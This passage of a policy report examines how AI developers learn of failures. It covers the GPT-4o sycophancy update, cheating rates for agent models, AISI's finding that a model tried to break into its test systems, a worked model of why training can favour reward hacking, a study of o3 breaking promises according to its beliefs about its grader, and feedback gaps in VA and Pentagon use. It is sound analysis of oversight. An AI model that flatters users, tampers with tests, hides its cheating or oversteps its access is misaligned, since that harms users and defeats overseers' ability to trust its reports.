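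OpenAI's evaluations of the update generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model and OpenAI compared their reactions with those to the old one. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none specifically identified sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and released the update.

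OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

User feedback helped cause the fault, but it was also among the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw the update. A user who clicks thumbs-up is rating one pleasant answer, whereas the problem was a pattern across many answers. People may notice that pattern only after using the model for a few days or comparing their experiences with others'.

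OpenAI reacted within days, much faster than Anthropic did in its two cases. But OpenAI had just released one large update to everybody, so it knew which change to investigate. Anthropic had to separate the effects of several faults that had reached different users at different times.

If OpenAI had measured only how much people liked the product, it might have kept the update. A developer competing for users has a reason to flatter them, and guaranteed sales would weaken that reason.

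### Cheating that looks like success

Users can see flattery, even if they enjoy it, but they are less likely to see an agent cheat. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One of its measures is the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

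Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, also reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The margins of error are wide: Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences between models may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between 4% and 60% is far too large for that.

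In one example Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The person who asked for the space would have been satisfied, while the other team would have lost its file and might never have found out why.

Private customers can stop using any of these models, but this evidently didn't eliminate cheating, since developers still released some models that cheated in more than half of the runs. Customers may not have noticed the cheating, or may have accepted it for a lower price or a faster answer. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it is not entirely independent of the companies it ranks.

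The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked for cheating had cheated. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tests of hacking skill, in which a model must find a hidden sequence of characters without leaving the permitted part of a simulated network. Some models searched the internet for solutions or attacked systems that were off limits. One test was impossible to solve because of a setup mistake, and a model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, which set off a security alert.

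Customers can't reliably detect cheating by asking the model. When AISI tried this, the models' answers did not consistently disclose the cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. The models' written reasoning often left it out too. AISI relied on a second AI system to read the full record of each test, and its staff also review records by hand before publishing results on a model's capabilities. Few customers have the time or the records to do the same.

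Skilled users sometimes notice when an AI system cheats. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving, mostly from places where programmers gather. They include 622 reports of destructive actions, 328 of sycophancy, 217 of reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) and 45 of tampering with tests. The project has not verified the reports, and an AI system sorted them into categories. The reports also don't measure how much cheating goes unnoticed. Deleted files may be more common in the collection than faked results simply because they are easier to see.

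### Why training can favour cheating

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so the result depends on what the scorer can detect. Suppose a developer trains an agent to repair programs and gives it one point whenever the program passes a set of tests. The agent succeeds 60% of the time when it works honestly, and when it fails, it reports the failure and gets no points. It could also cheat by altering the tests so that the program always passes. If the scorer catches 30% of cheats and gives them no points, cheating earns an average of 0.7 points and honest work earns 0.6, so training will favour cheating.

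In this example, honest work scores better only if

*share of cheats caught > 1 − success rate of honest work*

If a system succeeds honestly on 60% of attempts at a task, the scorer has to catch more than 40% of cheats for honest work to score better on average. On a harder task, with an honest success rate of 20%, it has to catch more than 80%. The incentive to cheat is therefore strongest on difficult work, where a checker is also most likely to be fooled. Deducting a point for each cheat caught, instead of scoring it zero, lowers the thresholds to just over 20% for the easier task and just over 40% for the harder one.

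Customers can make the same mistake as the scorer. They are pleased to see that every test has passed, but may respond to an honest admission of failure by giving a thumbs-down or trying a rival product. If the developer trains on those reactions, it rewards the agent that deceived its customer.

Catching some of the cheats may not be enough to prevent others when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. A buyer that accepts any work passing a known test may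 therefore lead some agents to cheat on it.

### Models that follow their grader

A model that behaves well only because it expects good behaviour to score well is harder to detect than an agent that cheats, because cheating leaves evidence in the agent's work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) is a study of this tendency by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. It calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers.

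A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. Customers cannot tell them apart, and more training of the same kind cannot correct the difference because both models score equally well. The researchers had to create a conflict between the grader and the developer rather than describe one in the instructions, because a capable model may recognise a test and give the answer the testers seem to want.

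The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, company memos and training manuals, and trained two copies of the model on different sets. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. If the copies then behaved differently, the researchers could measure whose wishes had more influence.

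Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
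|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference in promise-keeping between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version also responded more strongly to what it thought the grader wanted in a test where it could falsify reports. A customer who encountered the late version only when it believed it had an honest grader would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time, and would have had good reason to trust it. The customer could not have learned from that record that it might break most of its promises if it formed a different belief about the grader.

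Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on models they had trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. The method usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, though it was unreliable for the model trained to please users. They then tested a version of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, that other researchers had trained to cheat. In a choice between two equally good ways of writing code, the grader's supposed preference changed the ordinary model's behaviour by 33 percentage points and the cheating model's by 86. Learning to cheat on tests seems to have made the model more attentive to its grader in general.

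The o3 versions were not products. OpenAI had given them no safety training, and the researchers had planted the beliefs that produced the conflict. The increase during training was smaller and less certain in some other programming tests. The study is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce this tendency, but it does not show how common the tendency is in the systems customers use.

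Ordinary use would not have revealed this tendency, whether or not customers were free to leave. The study of o3 required access to unfinished versions of the model, which only OpenAI could give. Outside researchers don't need permission to study a model that anyone can download, such as gpt-oss-120b, but they need the developer's cooperation to study most leading systems.

### Which sources reveal which failures

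Developers can only design tests for problems they have thought of. OpenAI's pre-release checks included no test for sycophancy, and Anthropic's evaluations missed faults that programmers noticed at work. Developers also have to act on the results. When the GPT-4o update came out, OpenAI was using its tests for factual errors and deception more to track overall progress than to block releases. It has since promised to treat such problems as possible grounds for blocking a release.

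Tests and customers can also reinforce each other, because results published by outsiders let customers switch developers over failures they could not have found themselves. A company choosing an agent cannot easily see how often it cheats, but it can read Gray Swan's scores and buy from a developer that does better. A buyer that cannot easily switch could read the same scores but would find it hard to act on them.

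Usage records can help developers find failures that nobody reports, because they may show users repeating a question, correcting an answer or giving up. They are less helpful when users are content with a bad answer, and developers may have little access to usage records from government systems. The ratings below are judgments based on the cases above, not measurements.

| Type of failure | Lost sales | Complaints | Usage records | Designed tests | Outside researchers |
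|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outages and lost quality | Late, and no help in finding the cause | Good, once they exceed the normal level | Good for outages, weaker for quality | Useful, but missed several faults at Anthropic | Can confirm a decline, seldom its cause |
| Factual error | Weak, since few customers check | Good only from people who know the facts | Weak, unless users record corrections | Good where the right answer is known | Good if they can see the source material |
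| Flattery | May reward the fault | Mixed, since users may like it | May reward the fault | Good if someone thinks to test for it | Good |
| Cheating on tasks | Weak, unless someone publishes a measure | Some, mainly from skilled users | Good if the full record exists and someone reviews it | Good, though agents may cheat on these too | Good |
| Hidden aims | Almost none | Almost none | Weak | The best source, but incomplete | Useful, but often dependent on the developer for access |

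## What feedback is lost when a government uses an AI system?

When Claude Code got worse, programmers could complain directly to the company that made it. A report of a fault in a government's AI system usually has to pass through more people. A person harmed by a mistake has to reach an official, who has to recognise the mistake and report it. The agency then has to tell its supplier, which may be a reseller or another contractor rather than the company that built the model. The report can get lost at any of these steps, even if no one tries to hide it.

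### AI-written notes in veterans' hospitals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), published on June 11, examines how staff there use AI chat tools and how the department would learn of mistakes. Between October 14, 2025, and February 5, 2026, the inspectors read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes, and interviewed leaders of the health service and the IT office. They did not measure how often the tools were wrong.

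Staff could use two general-purpose tools with patients' information, VA GPT, which the department created, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician pastes in information about a patient, adds an instruction (a prompt), and can copy the answer into the medical record. VA could not measure how much clinical work staff did this way, so the inspectors looked at an app, built by two employees, in which colleagues shared their prompts. Of its 135 prompts, 79 were clinical: 56 for writing notes, 17 for summaries and six for other purposes.

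Suppose a doctor asks VA GPT to turn her notes from a visit into an entry for the medical record. The patient stopped taking a blood thinner last month, but the entry lists it among his current medicines. The doctor is behind schedule and signs the entry without noticing the error.

Mistakes like this are probably not rare. The inspectors cited Asgari and colleagues (2025), who found that 1.5% of sentences in AI-written clinical notes contained something invented, and judged 44% of those inventions serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. If such errors were spread evenly, a 20-sentence note would have about a one in eight chance of containing a serious one. The rate depends on the model and the prompt, so VA's rate could be much lower or higher.

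Two months later, a surgeon reads the entry and postpones the patient's operation. The patient then explains that he no longer takes the drug. The surgeon corrects the record, but VA does not tag AI-written notes, so he can't tell that an AI tool wrote the entry and assumes that his colleague made a mistake.

If he is conscientious, he also files a report in the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which VA shares with the Defense Department. In 2025 the system's list of causes did not include AI, so he would probably report a medication error. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

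That result could mean AI tools had not yet contributed to any incident, but the missing tag and category make it weak evidence of safety. The AI lead at VA's National Center for Patient Safety told the inspectors that a safety manager might classify an incident by what happened to the patient and never identify an AI tool's role in it.

The patient safety centre also had little contact with the two small teams responsible for AI. Its AI lead had tried to arrange joint work with the health service's digital office but managed only one meeting. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an early warning issued in January, reported that the health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. One of the two teams, the National AI Institute, had three staff. GAO has reported that VA struggles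 to hire people for AI work and to fund it.

Staff could discuss faults in an internal forum for feedback on VA GPT, which the AI team ran. The forum had 10,997 active users in 90 days, who wrote 1,303 posts and replies. But people will report an AI tool's mistake there only if they know about it, and the surgeon does not.

### Why one tool had safeguards and another did not

VA was also trying out Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that listens to a patient's visit and drafts the note. The department classed it as "high-impact", a federal category for AI uses that can significantly affect people's health, safety or rights. VA therefore had to test the tool before use, monitor it afterwards, train staff and collect their feedback.

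VA did not put the chat tools in this category, although 56 of the 79 clinical prompts were for writing notes. A tool without a feedback process could therefore produce the same kind of note as a tool with one. VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and said that users were responsible for checking the results. The VA Office of Inspector General rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that can go directly into a patient's record.

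The leaders had a reason to move quickly. The White House budget office had told agencies to remove bureaucratic obstacles to AI, and one leader said the guidance was to push risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level". A hospital that makes its approved tools hard to use may also drive staff to unapproved ones. But the same guidance required safeguards proportionate to the risk, and a doctor who checks her own notes cannot see that 50 colleagues have corrected the same kind of error.

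The inspectors made three recommendations. VA should decide which clinical uses of chat tools to allow and who oversees them. It should consider extending the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools. It should also add AI to its patient safety programmes and train staff to recognise and report AI-related incidents. VA agreed with the first recommendation in principle and with the other two in full, and aims to complete all three by April 2027.

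Some changes came sooner. After the January warning, VA gave the patient safety centre a place on a committee that assesses AI, and the centre began working to add an AI category to the reporting system. VA also plans penalties for staff who use the tools inappropriately. The penalties may prevent some careless use, but they also give doctors a reason not to mention that an AI tool wrote a faulty note.

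### From the agency to the developer

Even if VA learned of the error, its supplier might not. The inspectors focused on communication within the department, so their review offers little evidence of what Microsoft hears about Copilot Chat. Agencies often do not keep the information they would need to pass on. In a report on how agencies buy AI, GAO found that VA, the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many agencies, were not prepared to collect lessons from their purchases. Officials said their policies did not require it.

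Data rules are another obstacle. An engineer who wanted to reproduce the blood-thinner error would need the doctor's notes, her prompt and the tool's answer, all of which contain a patient's medical information. Under budget office guidance from April 2025, summarised by JD Supra, agencies should let a vendor collect and keep their information only when the vendor needs it to perform the contract. The vendor also needs the agency's express consent to train publicly available models on non-public data.

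GSA has proposed stricter terms in a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). According to Holland & Knight (2026), the first draft would have prohibited a contractor from using government data to improve any AI model for other customers or for commercial purposes. The draft's ownership terms also covered the government's "feedback" about a system, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. GSA published a second draft in June 2026. Pub K Group reports that it kept the ban on training, alongside a duty to notify the government of incidents.

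These rules are reasonable, since veterans did not agree to let a software company learn from their medical records. The rules also allow some feedback. A hospital could tell the supplier that the tool overlooks changes in medication, or write notes for an invented patient that trigger the same mistake. But someone has to do that work, whereas a programmer can often send the developer the faulty output unchanged.

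GSA's proposed clause would also bar American suppliers from reusing government data in commercial products, a benefit that the Chinese facial-recognition firms got from their public contracts.

### Classified networks

Developers can learn even less about what happens on military networks. According to Scientific American, Claude entered classified systems in late 2024 on a platform run by Palantir, a data analysis company. This arrangement put Palantir between the users and Anthropic.

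Anthropic later made models for national security work, called Claude Gov, and limited them to people working in classified environments (The Washington Times, 2025). These models refuse fewer requests that involve classified material. If that difference causes a new kind of failure, the public will not encounter it and so cannot complain about it.

In March 2026, Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, told a court that the company could not see prompts or other data that military users entered into Claude. It could supply an update only if the government and its cloud provider approved, according to AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). In a second court filing a month later, described in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company argued that it had no visibility into its technology once the Pentagon deployed it, though the Pentagon could test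 models beforehand.

Anthropic had an interest in stressing how little access it had, because it was answering the accusation that it might interfere with Claude in wartime. The dispute ended with the Pentagon blacklisting the company, and an appeals court upheld that decision, as reported in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic's continued access to its military systems would create an unacceptable risk, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US govt says Anthropic AI an ‘unacceptable risk’ to military* (2026). A developer that wants detailed records of its model's failures needs some of the access that worried the Pentagon.

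In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a February 28 missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US military had used a targeting platform that ran Claude and had struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Amodei said this use did not violate Anthropic's policies because a human made the final decision.

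Taken at face value, his answer means that more than three months after the strike, the head of the company did not know whether there was a fault to look for. It is not evidence that Claude contributed to the strike, but if a Claude model had misread an old record about the building, Anthropic's engineers could not have begun to correct the problem in the next version.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, describes a different arrangement. Under the agreement, OpenAI's models will run only in the cloud, behind safety software that the company operates and updates. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will work with the military and help improve the systems. Using a model on a classified network therefore need not shut out its developer completely.

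However, these measures are mainly meant to stop the military from using the models for mass domestic surveillance or for directing autonomous weapons. Software that detects forbidden uses would not necessarily flag a permitted intelligence summary that gives the wrong location. The contract terms that OpenAI published do not require the military to report such mistakes. An engineer with clearance who saw one might also be unable to describe it to the colleagues without clearance who trained the model.

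### The Pentagon's own oversight

When developers cannot see how their models perform, the military has to watch for failures itself. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, examined the Pentagon's Responsible AI programme, which is meant to make its AI systems safe and trustworthy. As of February 2026, a central division that supports this work through testing, assessment and monitoring had filled three of its 10 authorised positions. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Oliverio (2026) also reported the staff shortage in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

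The council where different parts of the military discuss AI problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of those parts told GAO that they had difficulties during those months that working together could have eased, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

GAO also surveyed 10 military services, agencies and commands about one AI use each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), seven said they would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether they would. The Marine Corps said tools for checking AI were not available on its classified network. The Air Force said suppliers revealed too little about the data and algorithms in their models.

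Ten examples cannot represent the department, which had counted 378 uses of AI and thought the true number was higher. The central division was never supposed to monitor every use, which is mainly the job of the services and agencies. Its staff shortage matters more for spotting a fault that several services or agencies have encountered separately.

### How many reports reach the developer

The following calculation uses invented figures to show how these losses combine. Suppose an AI model fails once in every 10,000 sessions, whoever uses it. The public has 10 million sessions a day and reports 1% of failures directly to the developer. Officials have 200,000 sessions a day and report 0.1% of failures, and their agencies forward half of those reports to the developer.

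| | Public use | Government use |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions a day | 10,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Failures a day | 1,000 | 20 |
| Share of failures reported | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of reports forwarded | 100% | 50% |
| Reports reaching the developer | 10 a day | 1 in 100 days |
| Failures for each report received | 100 | 2,000 |

If the developer needs five similar reports to recognise a pattern, it will get them from the public in half a day. It will wait 500 days to get them from the government, and the model will fail 10,000 times in that period.

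The developer receives a thousand times as many reports from the public as from the government. The difference in the number of sessions accounts for a factor of 50, the government's lower reporting rate for a factor of 10, and its failure to forward reports for a factor of 2. The number of sessions therefore has the largest effect on how long the developer waits for reports. But any small customer would produce few reports, including a private firm that could cancel at any time.

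The reporting rate matters most to the claim about lost feedback. Together with the forwarding rate, it determines how many people a fault affects before the developer hears about it. If officials reported 1% of failures, as the public does, the developer would get a report every 10 days, after 200 failures instead of 2,000. If agencies forwarded every report but officials still reported only 0.1% of failures, the developer would get one every 50 days.

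A reporting rate of 0.1% for officials is plausible because it is close to the estimate of one report for every 900 faulty summaries at the Home Office, although that estimate also depends on uncertain assumptions. The 1% rate for the public is only a guess.

The missing reports also matter much less when private customers use the same model for similar work, because the developer can learn of the fault from the 10 public reports a day and repair it for everyone. The loss is most serious for models made only for the government and for tasks that few private customers perform, such as summarising asylum interviews.

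### Where government channels work better

Staff use VA's patient safety system to report both harm and close calls, which ordinary customer feedback seldom captures. A nurse who notices a wrong dose before giving it can report it, and the department can then investigate the root cause. A safety report can describe how an AI system's answer nearly harmed a patient, while a thumbs-down rating shows the developer only that someone disliked the answer.

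The system could not connect an incident to an AI tool. Fixing this by adding a category and tagging AI-written notes should be much easier than persuading hospital staff to start reporting close calls. The reports would still go to VA, which would have to pass the relevant ones to the supplier.

Some officials can also report problems directly to the vendor. Under a December 2025 budget office memo, agencies that buy large language models must give users a way to tell the vendor about answers that violate the government's "Unbiased AI Principles", according to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025). These principles call for truthful and ideologically neutral answers, so a factual error might qualify. But a doctor who finds the wrong medicine in a note may not think of it as bias. The rule also exempts national security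 systems, according to Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. Developers have the least information about those systems.

For high-impact uses, federal rules require agencies to provide remedies or appeals and to consider feedback from users and the public, which is more than most private customers can expect. But an appeal helps the supplier only if the agency records that the AI system caused the error, which the hypothetical benefits office did not do.

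### Which losses the guarantee causes

Several of these obstacles would remain if every agency could change suppliers tomorrow.

| Cause | How it stops a report | Would it remain under full competition? |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed demand | The supplier has less reason to ask for reports, and officials expect less from complaining | No |
| Secrecy | The developer cannot see prompts, answers or incidents | Yes |
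| Privacy and data rules | The agency cannot freely share the record of a failure | Yes |
| Weak administration | Nobody tags AI output, collects reports or forwards them | Mostly, though agencies with a real choice may take more care |
| Faults that users cannot see | Nobody knows that there is anything to report | Yes |

In the VA review, reports about VA GPT and Copilot Chat could get lost in the same way, even though Copilot Chat came from a commercial supplier and VA GPT was the department's own product, with no outside sale to guarantee. Ambient AI Scribe had a feedback process because VA had classed it as high-impact. In this case, that administrative decision explains the difference between the tools better than guaranteed sales do.

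The Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic show even more clearly that secrecy can limit feedback without guaranteed procurement. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude while the Pentagon was a customer, even though the Pentagon was free to drop the company and later did. Private hospitals and banks also have to protect their records from AI suppliers, so the need for privacy is not unique to government.

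A guarantee could still make the other obstacles worse, because a supplier that might lose the contract has more reason to pay for engineers with security clearances, build a simple report button or help an agency write test cases that contain no real patient data. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon shows that a supplier can negotiate more access. But OpenAI said its aim was to enforce its limits on how the military uses its models, so the agreement is poor evidence that competition produces better feedback.

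Captive procurement may also weaken administration, because an agency that cannot change suppliers has less use for evidence of its supplier's faults. But agencies that have a choice can also keep poor records. The four agencies that were not prepared to collect lessons buy AI from many companies and could have used those lessons when choosing the next product.

To measure the effect of the guarantee, a researcher would need two agencies that use the same AI product under the same secrecy and privacy rules, only one of which can easily switch to another product. If officials reported 0.1% of failures at the agency that can't easily switch and 0.2% at the other, the guarantee would explain a factor of two in the thousandfold gap between government and public reports.

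## How assured is government demand for AI, and how much does it weigh?

Between September 2023 and March 2026, US federal agencies signed 1,743 contracts that mention AI in their descriptions, according to *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, a Brookings Institution study by Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026). The agencies committed $7.2 billion to these contracts, which have a combined ceiling of $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of that ceiling. This money can weaken a supplier's incentive to fix faults only if the supplier can count on receiving it and it makes up a large share of the supplier's income.

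### Commitments and ceilings

A contract's ceiling is the most the government can spend under it, and the amount actually committed can be much smaller. In June 2025, for example, the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract with a ceiling of $200 million but committed just under $2 million at the start. OpenAI would get the rest only if officials decided to fund more work, and they could decline if they disliked the early results.

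Agencies like high ceilings because they can then buy more without holding another competition. A high ceiling therefore has some value to the supplier, but the agency still decides whether to buy. Denford and colleagues found that most of the $91.8 billion is in contracts that set a separate price for each order. A long agreement can also leave the amount of spending open. *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access* (Jamison, 2026) describes a 27-month federal agreement that gives agencies a discount but charges them by usage.

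According to Brookings' 2024 count, federal agencies had committed $675 million to AI. That figure and $355 million are both cited as the 2024 baseline for federal AI spending, but the $355 million is the total of the ceilings in Brookings' 2022 count, not money committed.

| Brookings count | Period of the contracts | Committed | Total of ceilings | Share committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | October 2016 to January 2022 | $261 million | $355 million | 74% |
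| 2024 | January 2022 to September 2023 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 15% |
| 2026 | September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 8% |

The periods differ in length, so the growth is slower than it looks. Commitments rose more than tenfold between the last two counts, but commitments per year of contracts rose only about sevenfold. The share committed has also fallen sharply, perhaps partly because agencies have had little time to place orders under the newest contracts. Even so, a supplier that judged its security by the headline totals would have become much more confident than the commitments justified.

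The count is rough because a search for "AI" in contract descriptions picks up projects in which AI plays a minor part and misses AI features that agencies buy as part of ordinary office software. Most of the contracts went through open competition, but a significant number did not.

### A leading supplier loses its customer

At the start of 2026, Anthropic's position as a government AI supplier seemed very secure. It had announced a $200 million Pentagon contract, and Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, according to a Reuters story in Air Force Times (2026). Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

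Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its timeline on a court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On March 3 he determined that using Claude in Pentagon systems was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

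The Pentagon argued that a supplier must not "insert itself into the chain of command", as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and would not touch operational decisions. Other customers soon followed the Pentagon. The Treasury, NASA and the government's personnel office had stopped using Anthropic's technology or planned to, according to FedScoop, after President Trump told agencies to remove it. OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

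AI suppliers can no longer assume that federal sales will continue whatever they do. But the dispute over Claude was about terms of use, and many people who used the model thought it was the best they had. Other developers could learn from the dispute that refusing the Pentagon's terms is dangerous, but not what happens to a supplier whose model makes too many mistakes.

The Pentagon might object that the restrictions were a defect, since a model that refuses a lawful task during an operation has failed its user. The appeals court accepted a version of this argument, finding enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable for military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). But a wrong grid reference in a fluent summary is harder to notice than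 a refusal, and errors of that kind played no part in the reported reasons for the decision.

### How hard it was to stop using Claude

In March, Pentagon staff did not want to stop using Claude. Air Force Times reported that some were delaying the switch and kept building automated tasks with Claude, while others were searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. The head of IT at one federal agency planned to switch slowly, hoping for a settlement. Palantir's Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, so Palantir had to rebuild parts of it. Joe Saunders, the head of a government contractor, said certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

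The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Anthropic's models. On September 10, eight days after the 180 days ran out, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models, and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A month later, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the replacement was complete and had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

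Both men had reasons to make the change sound easy. Michael was defending his department's policy, and Palantir sells software that lets customers switch between models. Neither gave accuracy figures from before and after the change. If the new models misread more intelligence reports than Claude did, months could pass before anyone noticed.

The Pentagon was therefore less locked in to Claude than its staff had believed, but it switched because the defence secretary ordered it to. An agency that weighed a rival's lower error rate against the switching cost, as in the renewal rule for the hypothetical benefits office, might have stayed with Claude even if Claude had been the worse model. The episode shows that the Pentagon could bear the cost of switching, but it is unclear whether ordinary errors would ever lead an agency to switch.

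The Pentagon may now find it easier to leave an AI supplier. Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake, whatever one thinks of the dispute. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform for its staff now offers Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, and Stan quotes Sankar as saying that people who build applications choose their own models. An official who distrusts one model can open another without asking a contract manager. If the Pentagon pays by use, the first model's supplier loses money when officials switch.

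According to Michael, people working on Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok "way faster than both of them". Most users still can't judge a model's accuracy even after using it, so a free choice among the three could favour the fastest over the most careful.

Litigation continues in two cases, because the government acted against Anthropic under two laws. In California, District Judge Rita Lin ruled in August 2026 that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. Her decision was still in effect on September 25, when the appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic in the other case by two votes to one. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The dissenting judge thought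 that the law did not cover a contractor that was open about its restrictions.

Anthropic petitioned the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to reconsider its decision. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. As of November 20, the court had not granted a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

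### Grok's public failures

Grok, by contrast, failed publicly. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic messages on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Six days later, the Pentagon announced new AI contracts with Grok's developer, xAI, and with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

The posts may have affected sales to civilian agencies. Wired reported that the General Services Administration (GSA) had dropped Grok from a planned set of AI offers after the July episode. If so, the exclusion was short. In September 2025, GSA announced that agencies could buy Grok for 42 cents per agency.

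Around the start of 2026, users of X got Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and of children, and regulators in several countries opened investigations. On January 12, while the scandal was still in the news, Hegseth said that Grok would join the Pentagon's networks. It became available on GenAI.mil on August 31, in a version approved for sensitive but unclassified data, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

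xAI does not appear to have lost a federal contract over either episode. This could have an innocent explanation. The Pentagon had presumably chosen its suppliers before July 8, and a chatbot that posts abuse on a social network may still be good at checking a logistics plan. The military version also has its own settings. But in March 2026 an IT contractor told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. That complaint concerns the kind of work the Pentagon wants done, and the rollout went ahead.

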